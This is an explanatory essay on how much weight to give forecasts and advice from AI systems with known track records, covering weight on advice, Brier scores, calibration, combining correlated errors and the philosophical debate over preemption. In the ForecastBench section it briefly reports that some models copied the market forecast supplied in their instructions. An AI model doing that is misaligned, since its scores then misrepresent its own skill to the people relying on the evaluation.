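# How to weight advice from AI systems with known track records

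## What are a track record and a weight on advice?

Advice taking is the use of another's opinion in forming one's own. Psychologists study how far people move toward advice, while statisticians, economists and philosophers ask how far they ought to move. In the early experiments the adviser was another person, but today it may be an AI system. Some AI systems have a track record, which is a tally of their past judgments compared with what turned out to be true.

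A manager orders stock for a shop that sells patio heaters. Based on last year's sales and conversations with customers, she expects to sell 100 heaters in November. The shop's AI forecasting system predicts 140. For two years the shop has recorded the system's monthly forecasts next to the actual sales, so she can look up how far it has missed and in which direction. She orders 112. Her weight on the advice is the share of the distance from 100 to 140 that she moved. The record of past forecasts and sales is the system's track record, which could justify moving further or not moving at all.

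### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley brought this situation into the laboratory in 1995, in a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the decision maker. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, describe a typical version. Undergraduates first write down the year of a historical event, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls. They then see somebody else's estimate of the same year, whether they want it or not. Last, they give a final estimate, which may simply repeat the first, and they earn a small bonus if it is more accurate than average. Because the first estimate comes before the advice, the researcher can see what the advice changed:

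weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the manager, the weight is (112 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 12/40 = 0.3. Her order is therefore a weighted average of the AI's number and her own: 0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 100 = 112. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own number, 1 would mean she adopted the AI's, and 0.5 would mean she ordered the average of the two.

Weight on advice measures how far a judge moves toward the advice, not whether that was the right distance. A weight of 0.5 gives the judge and a single, equally good adviser equal influence. But if the advice is the average of four independent people's estimates, a weight of 0.5 gives the judge's own estimate four times the influence of each of theirs. Weighting all five estimates equally would take a weight of 0.8.

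Averages of the measure also need care. The mean weight in laboratory studies is about 0.39, but individual weights cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. If six people in ten keep their own number and the other four adopt the advice, the average is 0.4, although nobody moved 40% of the way toward it. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) therefore models advice taking in two stages. People first decline, adopt or compromise, and only those who compromise then need a weight between 0 and 1.

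The formula fails when the advice equals or is very close to the first estimate. If both are 100, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the advice is 101 and the manager, on reflection, orders 103, her weight is 3, which is meaningless. Løhre and Halkjelsvik ran into both problems in a Norwegian television game in which contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day. Of 147 judgments made with advice, they dropped three because the advice equaled the first estimate, and they trimmed ten others whose weights fell below 0 or above 1.

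The weight on advice can also mislead when the advice is close to the first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports an experiment in which 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals and then saw advice that supposedly came from a strong earlier participant. A program had actually generated the advice by adjusting each student's own first estimate up or down by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, students left their estimate unchanged about 80% of the time, which gives a weight of zero, but their confidence rose. They had used the advice as confirmation, although a weight of zero implies that they ignored it. The same pattern appeared when other students estimated the calories in food.

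Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose replacing the ratio with weights that a regression estimates from many judgments, so that a few tiny denominators cannot dominate the result. They also object that the ratio ties research to one experimental design. The ratio requires a numerical answer and a first estimate, so it cannot be calculated for a manager who opens the AI's forecast before making their own estimate for November.

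### What a track record contains

A track record consists of the cases the adviser judged, their outcomes, a rule for scoring the judgments against the outcomes, and a comparison with other judges on the same or similar cases. A figure such as "90% accurate" leaves out most of this.

ForecastBench, a public test in which AI systems give probabilities for future events, has all four parts. A program generates its "dataset" questions from series such as stock prices, and its "market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people forecast or bet on events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that every question has a yes-or-no answer and that the questions resolved by April 2026 skewed toward short horizons and the dataset kind. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells human forecasts, but a buyer of AI advice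 would want to know these limits whoever reported them. The manager needs an estimate of a quantity, and a record on yes-or-no questions is only indirect evidence of how well a system estimates quantities.

A track record can also reflect judgment other than the model's. Good Judgment cites the ForecastBench team's finding that some models copied the current market forecast when their instructions included it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions. Those scores measure the market's skill at least as much as the model's.

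A track record is only as accurate as the outcomes recorded in it, and those are often hard to establish. Suppose the shop ran out of heaters last November after selling 90. The file lists sales of 90 against a forecast of 130, a miss of 40, but customers may have wanted 130, in which case the forecast of demand would have been correct.

The next step is to compare the AI system's accuracy with that of people. Human "superforecasters", people with exceptional past results in forecasting tournaments, answered a fixed set of ForecastBench questions in 2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, so the organizers adjust the scores for difficulty. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, after this adjustment, several systems' accuracy could no longer be distinguished from the superforecasters'.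 It also cautioned that the 2024 baseline grows less reliable as it ages. A head-to-head contest, in which both sides answer the same questions, doesn't need the adjustment. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The manager could make a similar comparison using her own forecasts for the same 24 months, if she wrote them down.

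### Accuracy, mean error and the Brier score

For quantities, the simplest score is the average size of the error, which ignores its direction. Suppose one system forecasts ten heaters too many every month, and another forecasts ten too many one month and ten too few the next. Both are off by ten on average, but their mean errors, which keep the plus and minus signs, are +10 and 0. The manager can correct the first system by subtracting ten from each forecast, but no such correction exists for the second.

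For yes-or-no forecasts, accuracy is the share of right answers. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, gives an invented example of a year of rain forecasts. It rained on 82 of the 120 days when the forecaster predicted rain, and it stayed dry on 222 of the 245 days when the forecaster predicted no rain. The forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. But 260 days were dry, so a forecaster who never predicted rain would have scored 71%. The working group uses "skill" to mean the improvement over such a simple reference. It also warns against pooling unlike cases, because a good overall score can come mostly from the easiest and most common kind.

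Many advisers give a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual score for these forecasts is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

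Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. Squaring the error achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 1.0 gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and every other report also does worse than 0.7.

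Published Brier scores use different scales, so a reader comparing two records should check which scale each uses. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. A forecast of 0.8 followed by rain scores 0.08 instead of 0.04. Brier's ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on this scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had answered 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. ForecastBench now converts its scores into a "Brier Index", on which higher is better. A perfect score is 100% and an uninformed guess scores 50%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results.

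### Calibration and discrimination

To decide which forecasts to trust, the manager needs to know how the adviser's confidence relates to its being right, which a single score cannot show. This relation has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If an adviser is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence come true. Discrimination is how well the adviser's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

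Imagine three advisers who each answer the same 100 two-choice questions and get 70 right. Adviser A is 70% confident in every answer. Adviser B is 90% confident in half of them, of which 45 are right, and 50% confident in the other half, of which 25 are right. Adviser C sorts the questions as B does but is 99% confident in the first half and 80% confident in the second. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination.

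| Adviser | Confidence: right answers | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70%: 70 of 100 | 70% | Yes | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 90%: 45 of 50; 50%: 25 of 50 | 70% | Yes | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C | 99%: 45 of 50; 80%: 25 of 50 | 70% | No | 0.22 | 0.74 |

A and B are equally accurate and both perfectly calibrated, but B is a more useful adviser. Someone working with B can follow the 50 confident answers, expecting five errors, and spend her time on the other 50, where B is only guessing. A's confidence doesn't help her decide which answers to check. Brier pointed out in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful, because a forecaster can achieve that match by quoting the long-run average every day.

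C has the worst Brier score of the three but is still a better adviser than A for anyone who has the record. Someone with the record can read C's "99%" as 90% and its "80%" as 50%, which makes C equivalent to B. No relabeling can make A equivalent to B. These numbers assume the frequencies are known exactly, but in a real 24-month record, luck alone can change them a good deal.

### Private information

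A track record covers the kinds of case that went into it, and the decision maker sometimes knows something that makes today's case different from those. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard illustration in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist's equation gives a 0.90 probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation's past success is still real, but no sensible person would rely on it tonight, because it has no term for broken legs.

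The doctor's report is private information, meaning evidence about the case that the decision maker has and the adviser lacks. If the manager expects a slow November because October was slow, and the AI has the October figures, her hunch is not based on private information. If a hotel phoned this morning to order 15 heaters and the AI's data stop at last night, she does have private information, provided that the order is unusual, because the AI's figure of 140 may already allow for the usual number of hotel orders.

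Private information can be a reason to move past the advice rather than back toward one's own first estimate. If the manager trusts the AI on everything except the hotel, she should order 155. Her weight on advice is then 55/40, or about 1.4, and a researcher who caps weights at 1 will count her as having simply adopted the advice.

### Taking advice, delegating and inspecting

So far the manager has been taking advice, which means she has her own estimate and lets the AI's estimate change it. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) distinguishes three ways to do this: choosing one of the two estimates, averaging them, or weighting them by how good each judge seems to be.

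She could instead delegate. The shop connects the forecasting system to the ordering system, which orders 140 heaters without her forming a view about November. The order is the same as if she had taken the AI's advice with a weight of 1, but a manager who looks at both numbers and chooses the AI's can still choose differently, and she will on the morning the hotel calls. Delegation keeps her errors out of the order, but it also keeps out her private information unless somebody builds a way to include it.

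She could instead inspect the system's reasoning. Suppose she opens the forecast and finds that the system treated a festival's one-time purchase of 40 heaters last November as ordinary demand. She then has grounds to reject the forecast of 140 without consulting the track record or making her own forecast. Inspection works only if the system shows its steps or evidence, these actually produced the number, and she can spot a mistake in them. Using a track record requires only past cases that resemble the present one and have known outcomes.

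## How much weight does an adviser's accuracy justify?

If the manager wrote down her own forecasts for the 24 months that the AI system's record covers, she can calculate how far to move toward its next forecast. She first removes any steady bias from both records, so that the remaining errors average zero. Their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error, measures their typical size. Suppose it is 10 heaters for her and 5 for the system. She also needs the correlation between the two sets of errors, because the best weight depends on it.

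### The best weight for two estimates

Let w be the weight on the AI's estimate, Sh and Sa the standard deviations of the human's and the AI's errors, and r their error correlation. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they rise and fall in step. The error in the manager's final number is w times the AI's error plus (1 − w) times her own, so its average square is

w²Sa² + (1 − w)²Sh² + 2w(1 − w) r Sh Sa

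As w increases, this expression falls to a minimum and then rises again. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight:

w = (Sh² − r Sh Sa) / (Sh² + Sa² − 2 r Sh Sa)

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, traces this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts.

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the best weight for the AI's forecast is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. The AI's typical error is half the manager's, but its forecast gets four times the weight of hers because the formula squares the errors. If she expects to sell 60 heaters in January and the AI predicts 70, she should order 68. The combined forecast has a typical error of 4.5, lower than the AI's 5, because her errors sometimes cancel the AI's.

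A plain average of the two estimates has a typical error of 5.6, which is worse than using the AI's estimate alone. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.39, the average in laboratory studies, the typical error is 6.4. That is much better than her unaided error of 10, but she would do better to copy the AI's estimate.

The picture changes when the errors are correlated:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the AI | Error at best weight | Error of plain average | Error at weight 0.39 |
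|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

With these numbers, the best weight on the AI's forecast at a correlation of 0.5 is exactly 1, because her error equals the AI's error plus unrelated noise. Her forecast therefore adds nothing useful to the AI's, even though she is right to within 10 heaters in most months.

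At a correlation of 0.8, she should move past the AI's number, away from her own. This can happen when both judges respond to the same misleading signal and she responds more strongly. If a warm week pulls the system's forecast down a little and hers down a lot, the gap between the forecasts indicates how much too low the system's is. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) gives the general condition that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here.

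The formula also works only if this month resembles the months in the record. With independent errors of 10 and 5, the two forecasts should typically differ by about 11 heaters, but in November they differed by 40. A gap that large would be very rare if both forecasts were still as accurate as their records, so the manager has reason to look for the cause before she weights them.

### Yes-or-no questions

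When the manager and the AI disagree about whether sales will exceed 100, she has to choose between yes and no, and odds show which is more likely to be right. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 70%, and that their errors are independent. The odds that the AI is right are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1, and the odds that the manager is right are 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. When they disagree, the odds in favor of the AI are 9 / 2.3, or about 3.9 to 1, so the AI is right in 79% of disagreements.

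Counting cases gives the same figure. In 100 cases, the AI alone is right in 27 and the manager alone in 7, so the AI is right in 27 of the 34 cases where only one of them is, or 79%. If she has only the two answers to go on, she should side with the AI every time. Her own answer then never changes the decision, but it does show how much to rely on that decision, because the two are right in 95% of the cases where they agree.

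Her 70% is an average over easy and hard cases, and sometimes she knows much more than usual. If she is 95% sure of this case, is well calibrated, and has evidence independent of the AI's, her evidence gives odds of 19 to 1 for her answer, while the AI's accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 for its answer. Taken together, these make her answer more likely to be right, at 68%. The two answers are equally likely when her confidence is 90%, the same as the AI's accuracy.

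When the answer is rarely yes, the calculation must also include the prior odds, and a second independent opinion can matter far more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the same patient, it is 83.1%. Two flags might therefore justify treatment where one would not. If the doctor and the AI had relied on the same X-ray, the second flag would add much less.

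The records of 90% and 70% are compatible with very different patterns of shared error:

| The AI's 10 errors in 100 cases | Both wrong | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None shared with the manager | 0 | 30 of 40 (75%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Independent of hers | 3 | 27 of 34 (79%) | 63 of 66 (95%) |
| All shared with the manager | 10 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |

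In the first row, the manager and the AI are never wrong together, so their agreement proves the answer is right. In the last row, the AI is wrong only when she is wrong too, so her agreement is a reason to be slightly less confident in the AI. To decide how much weight to give the AI's advice, she therefore needs to know how often they are wrong together, as well as how often each is wrong.

### How often people and AI systems err together

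Scoring both judges on the same cases shows directly how often they are wrong together. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (*Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026) propose that hospitals do this before they adopt a language model as a second reader. Clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and evaluators sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

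Such an audit needs a lot of data, as the same example shows. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. A pair passes only if the whole range of statistical uncertainty lies below this limit. At the example's error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A shop with 24 monthly forecasts can get only a rough idea of how correlated the errors are.

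Evidence from other settings can supply a starting guess, and it mostly points to a moderate positive correlation between people and AI systems:

- *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. Being right on the same images correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 between the human judgments and any one model, but at 0.66 to 0.84 between models.
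- *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a smaller difference on AI safety questions, with correlations of 0.41 between committees of three people and a model and 0.60 between two models. The committees scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%. Someone who could always pick the right answer when either had it would have scored 78% or 79%.
- Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found positively correlated errors between people and language models on forecasting and social science questions. Instructing the models to look for factors that others may have missed lowered the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

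Some of this correlation comes from the difficulty of the cases. In a 1986 experiment cited by Amoei and colleagues, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Judges who reason in quite different ways can likewise all get a hard case wrong, such as an ambiguous set of symptoms or a highly unusual month for heater sales.

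Two AI systems tend to share more errors than two human forecasters do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by only 6% when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 23% when the correlation is 0.2. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models shared more errors than weaker ones. A manager who wants an independent check on her forecasting system should therefore not expect much from a second, similar system.

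A person is often the more independent second judge, but independence cannot make up for a large difference in accuracy. If the manager's and the system's errors have a correlation of 0.3, her forecast deserves some weight as long as her typical error is less than about 3.3 times the system's. But if her typical error is 10 and the system's is 5, the best combination of their forecasts only reduces the error from 5.0 to 4.9.

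The correlation also depends on how the two judges work together. Zöller and colleagues found that physicians often had the correct diagnosis when language models missed it (*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, 2025). That independence can disappear once one judge sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial, in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. The manager should write her forecast before she opens the system's and keep hers out of the system's input.

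### The no-free-lunch theorem

Good calibration can't replace a joint record. Suppose the manager and the AI both know how sure they should be, and she follows whichever of them is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this rule can do worse than either judge alone, as can nearly every other rule of its kind.

Consider ten months in which both judges give a probability that sales will exceed 100:

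| Months | Manager's probability | AI's probability | Did sales exceed 100? | Following the more confident judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | Yes | Right |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes | Wrong |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | No | Right |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | No | Wrong |
| 1 | 40% | 80% | No | Wrong |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. Each gives a probability of 80% in five of the ten months, four of which turn out yes, and 40% in the other five, two of which turn out yes. If any probability above 50% counts as a yes, each judge is right in seven months. Following whichever judge is more confident each month gives the right answer in only six. Averaging the two probabilities also gives six, because the average in the last two rows is 60%, which counts as a yes.

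The rule fails because a judge's 80% forecasts are calibrated on average over all the months in which the judge gives them, but not necessarily in the months when the other judge disagrees. Here the 80% forecast is wrong in both of those months. Someone with the joint record could answer no whenever the two judges disagree and be right eight times out of ten.

The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions scored by the share of right answers. It assumes that every judge is calibrated and that a fixed rule turns their probabilities into a decision without any other information about the case. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate judge, whatever the situation. They prove that a reliable rule must essentially always follow the same judge. The one useful exception is when another calibrated judge gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Overruling the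 usual judge is then safe, but a probability of 95% is not enough to guarantee that.

That exception suggests that the AI should normally decide and the person should override only obvious mistakes. The doctor who knows about the broken leg is close to this case, unlike a manager with a hunch about November.

The theorem shows that each rule does badly in some situation, but it doesn't show that such situations are common. It is also consistent with the earlier calculation in which a manager who was 95% sure beat the AI, because that calculation assumed independent errors. Peng and colleagues identify independence and learning from joint records as the two ways to avoid the theorem's limitation. They argue that nobody can generally ensure that a person's errors are independent of an AI's, so guaranteeing that a rule won't do badly requires data on how the two perform together.

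### When advice helps, harms or should give way to automation

A joint record shows what the manager could gain from advice. Whether she does gain depends on how she combines it with what she knows. Amin and colleagues separate the two in a single equation:

benefit of advice = value the AI adds − penalty for combining badly

The net benefit of an AI's advice equals the value the AI adds minus a penalty for using the advice imperfectly. The value is how much expected loss would fall if someone who combined information perfectly had the AI's signal as well as the human's own information. The penalty is the expected loss added when the human's actual decision differs from that ideal one. This equation is exact for squared error and several related measures. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would have done better without the advice.

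Amin and colleagues work out when that happens by treating each estimate as an average of small, equally informative pieces of evidence, called cues. Their overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Suppose the manager has 10 cues and the AI has 40. The AI's typical error would then be half of hers, as in the example of 10 and 5. If they have no cues in common, the error correlation is 0 and the best weight on the AI is 0.8. If all 10 of her cues are among the AI's 40, the overlap is only 25%, but the correlation is 0.5 and the best weight on the AI is 1.

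People often ignore such overlap and treat two judgments as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same evidence. Enke and Zimmermann, among others, have observed this error, called correlation neglect, in laboratory experiments. For example, if a slow October has lowered both the manager's forecast for November and the system's, she may count the two low forecasts as separate reasons to expect a slow month. In the 10-and-40 example, a manager who neglects the correlation gives the AI a weight of 0.8 and has a typical error of 5.3, compared with 5.0 if she had used the AI's forecast alone.

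Amin and colleagues work out what happens when a person knows how accurate both judges are but always treats them as independent. The table below applies their formulas to a case where her own evidence is exactly as precise as the background knowledge everybody has. Precision is 1 divided by the average squared error, and the entries give the AI's precision as a multiple of hers.

| Share of the AI's evidence she already has | Best to decide alone | Best to take advice | Best to let the AI decide |
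|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Below 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Advice always improves on her unaided judgment when the overlap is below one half, but above that, advice from a weak AI makes her less accurate. For example, if the overlap is 60% and the AI has a fifth of her precision, using the advice perfectly would reduce her expected squared error by 1.7%. Double-counting adds 2.5%, so her error ends up 0.8% higher than without the advice. Advice from a strong AI improves on her own judgment, but because she double-counts, her final forecast is worse than the AI's, so she should let the AI decide.

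Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. For someone who keeps neglecting the overlap, Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone eventually does better as it improves. That conclusion depends on the overlap staying roughly constant. They argue that it will if better systems draw more cues from the same pool, but new sensors could change it, and so could a manager who talks to customers instead of rereading the sales figures. Her forecast would then be more useful in the combination even if it became no more accurate.

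The same six researchers later estimated the overlap from an experiment in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It varied by subject, from about 20% in math to almost nothing in moral reasoning. With so little overlap, double-counting can do little harm. The workers' larger mistake was giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

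Too little trust can protect people when the overlap is high. In the yes-or-no version of the model, once the overlap exceeds 50%, a weak AI harms a person who trusts it fully and neglects correlation. If she gives the AI half as much weight, harm begins only at 75%. But she also gains less from a strong AI, so letting the AI decide becomes the better choice sooner.

Kong and colleagues also tested a rule for choosing between a worker's answer and the AI's when the two disagreed. The rule selected the answer more likely to be correct, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. It outperformed the actual workers by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but did 1.4 points worse than them with Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers had an advantage with Llama, the weaker model, because they could read its specific answer and judge its reasoning,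 while the rule used only confidence and accuracy.

### When equal weights are safer

The best-weight formula requires the true size of each judge's errors, but the manager has only estimates from 24 months. A lucky or unlucky run changes the estimated weight and makes the combined forecast less accurate. Claeskens and colleagues show that, if the error in the weight is independent of the forecasts, the extra squared error is the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights avoid this extra error because nobody has to estimate them.

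Whether estimated weights beat a plain average depends on how much the judges differ in accuracy. Suppose their errors are independent, with standard deviations of 10 for the manager and 9 for the AI. The best weight on the AI is then 0.55, which gives a typical error of 6.69, compared with 6.73 for a plain average. To do better than the plain average, the manager would have to estimate the weight to within about 0.05. With 24 months of data, the typical error in the weight is about 0.10, so she should use the plain average. She would need about 90 months of data before estimated weights did better.

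With standard deviations of 10 and 5, by contrast, the same 24 months are plenty. Any weight on the AI between 0.5 and 1 beats the plain average, and the estimated weight is typically off by only about 0.07.

Correlations are harder to estimate than accuracy. If the manager observes a correlation of 0.5 over 24 months, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.75. With errors of 10 and 5, the best weight could then be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.25. Ignoring the correlation gives a weight of 0.8, which loses little here. If the correlation really is 0.5, that weight gives an error of 5.3 instead of 5.0, while the plain average gives 6.6. A large difference in accuracy affects the weight more than the exact correlation does. The correlation matters most when she decides whether her own forecast is worth making at all.

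Since the 1970s, forecasters have repeatedly seen simple averages match or beat elaborate weighting schemes, which Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. They also support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights.

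*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes that explanation. It argues that errors in the weights have almost no effect on the usual tests of forecast accuracy in large samples, and that uncertainty in the underlying forecasting models can instead hide real differences between weighting schemes. Under either explanation, a small theoretical advantage for unequal weights is unlikely to show up in practice.

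Wang and colleagues recommend equal weights when the historical record is short or when conditions have changed since it began. Both situations are common with AI advisers, because an updated system may have only a few months of results of its own. But much of this research combines forecasts of broadly similar quality, so it doesn't justify giving a poor forecaster the same weight as a good one.

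People who judge relative ability by feel face a similar choice between averaging two estimates and using the one that seems better. Soll and Larrick found that averaging works better in most situations unless the difference in ability is large and easy to detect. Bednarik and Schultze put the threshold at a factor of three in squared error when the errors are independent and the judge knows who is better. If the person's error is 10 and the AI's is 5, the factor is four, so copying the AI beats averaging. If the AI's error is 6, the factor is 2.8 and averaging is slightly better.

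Bednarik and Schultze also calculated what happens when judges overrate themselves. If two people are equally good but one believes her squared error is a third of the other's, she gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Her squared error falls by 37.5% compared with deciding alone, but a plain average would have cut it by 50%. Rough weighting does less harm when the adviser is much better. If a manager's error is 10 and the AI's is 5, and she overrates herself by the same factor of three, she still gives the AI a weight of 0.57 and does better than she would by averaging.

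If the manager has no record for the AI, even equal weights could make her forecast worse. Whether she can safely move toward the advice depends on the correlation between her errors and the AI's. If the correlation is zero or below, a small enough step toward the AI's forecast improves hers on average, provided there is some limit to how inaccurate the AI can be. If the correlation is 0.5 and her typical error is 10, a small step helps only if the AI's typical error is below 20. Byun and Wilder prove a related result for a decision maker who knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. The more positively correlated the errors are, the more accurate the AI must be, or the less accurate the person, before using the AI is sure to help.

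## Should a better judge's verdict replace one's own reasons?

The calculations so far took both the manager's estimate and the AI's as inputs, even when hers turned out to deserve no weight. Some philosophers argue that once she recognizes the AI as the better judge of heater sales, its verdict should replace her own reasons for expecting a different number, rather than be weighed against them. They call this preemption. Preempted reasons stay in her mind but no longer count. In Linda Zagzebski's example, a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may also be in a hurry or fear a ticket, but doesn't weigh these reasons against the law.

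### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Zagzebski applied it to belief in 2012. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls it the Track Record Argument. It has five steps:

1. On questions of a certain kind, an authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you weigh its verdict against your own reasons, you will sometimes still decide against it.
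3. When you decide against it, you will be wrong more often than the authority.
4. You will therefore be right less often than if you had adopted its verdict every time.
5. So if you want true beliefs, its verdict should replace your own reasons.

This argument fits the earlier yes-or-no example, in which the AI was right 90% of the time and the manager 70%, with independent errors. They disagreed in 34 of 100 cases, and the AI was right in 27 of those. If she kept her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right in 80 of the 100 cases, compared with 90 if she always adopted the AI's answer.

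Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always predict green, so they are right 75% of the time. People predict green on about 75% of the flashes, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if the order is random.

The third step is the weakest. Raz assumed that "there is no other relevant information available", but the manager sometimes has some. Suppose she picks out five of the 34 disagreements where she knows something the AI doesn't, such as a large phone order, and she is right in four of them. If she overrules the AI in only those five, she is right in 93 cases out of 100. If she is right in only two of the five, she is right in 89 cases and would have done better to copy the AI. Overruling it improves her results only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements she picks. She therefore needs both private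 information and the ability to tell when it matters, and only experiments can establish how often people have that ability.

For quantities, the argument for replacing her forecast with the AI's can fail even if she can't identify any private information. When their errors were independent, 10 for her and 5 for the AI, giving her forecast a fifth of the weight was more accurate than using the AI's alone.

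Under preemption, the manager also loses a useful warning, her own disagreement with the AI. If the AI's yes-or-no verdict replaces her reasons, she has to treat every answer as 90% reliable and can no longer use that disagreement to decide which answers to double-check.

### The total evidence view

Critics of preemption who hold the total evidence view treat an authority's verdict as one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the rest. Lackey compares experts to witnesses at a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides and evaluate all the testimony. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) distinguishes critics like Lackey, who reject preemption altogether, from moderates like himself, who accept it in some circumstances. A person who knows nothing about a question and has a highly reliable authority to consult may simply adopt its answer.

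Lackey objects to inferring from an authority's greater accuracy that its verdict should replace one's own reasons. Someone who kept their own reasons but always found them outweighed by the authority's verdict would be right exactly as often as someone who set those reasons aside. Lackey also argues that following the authority except when its verdict is highly doubtful would do better than always following it. By the calculation above, that is true only if the doubts are right more often than not.

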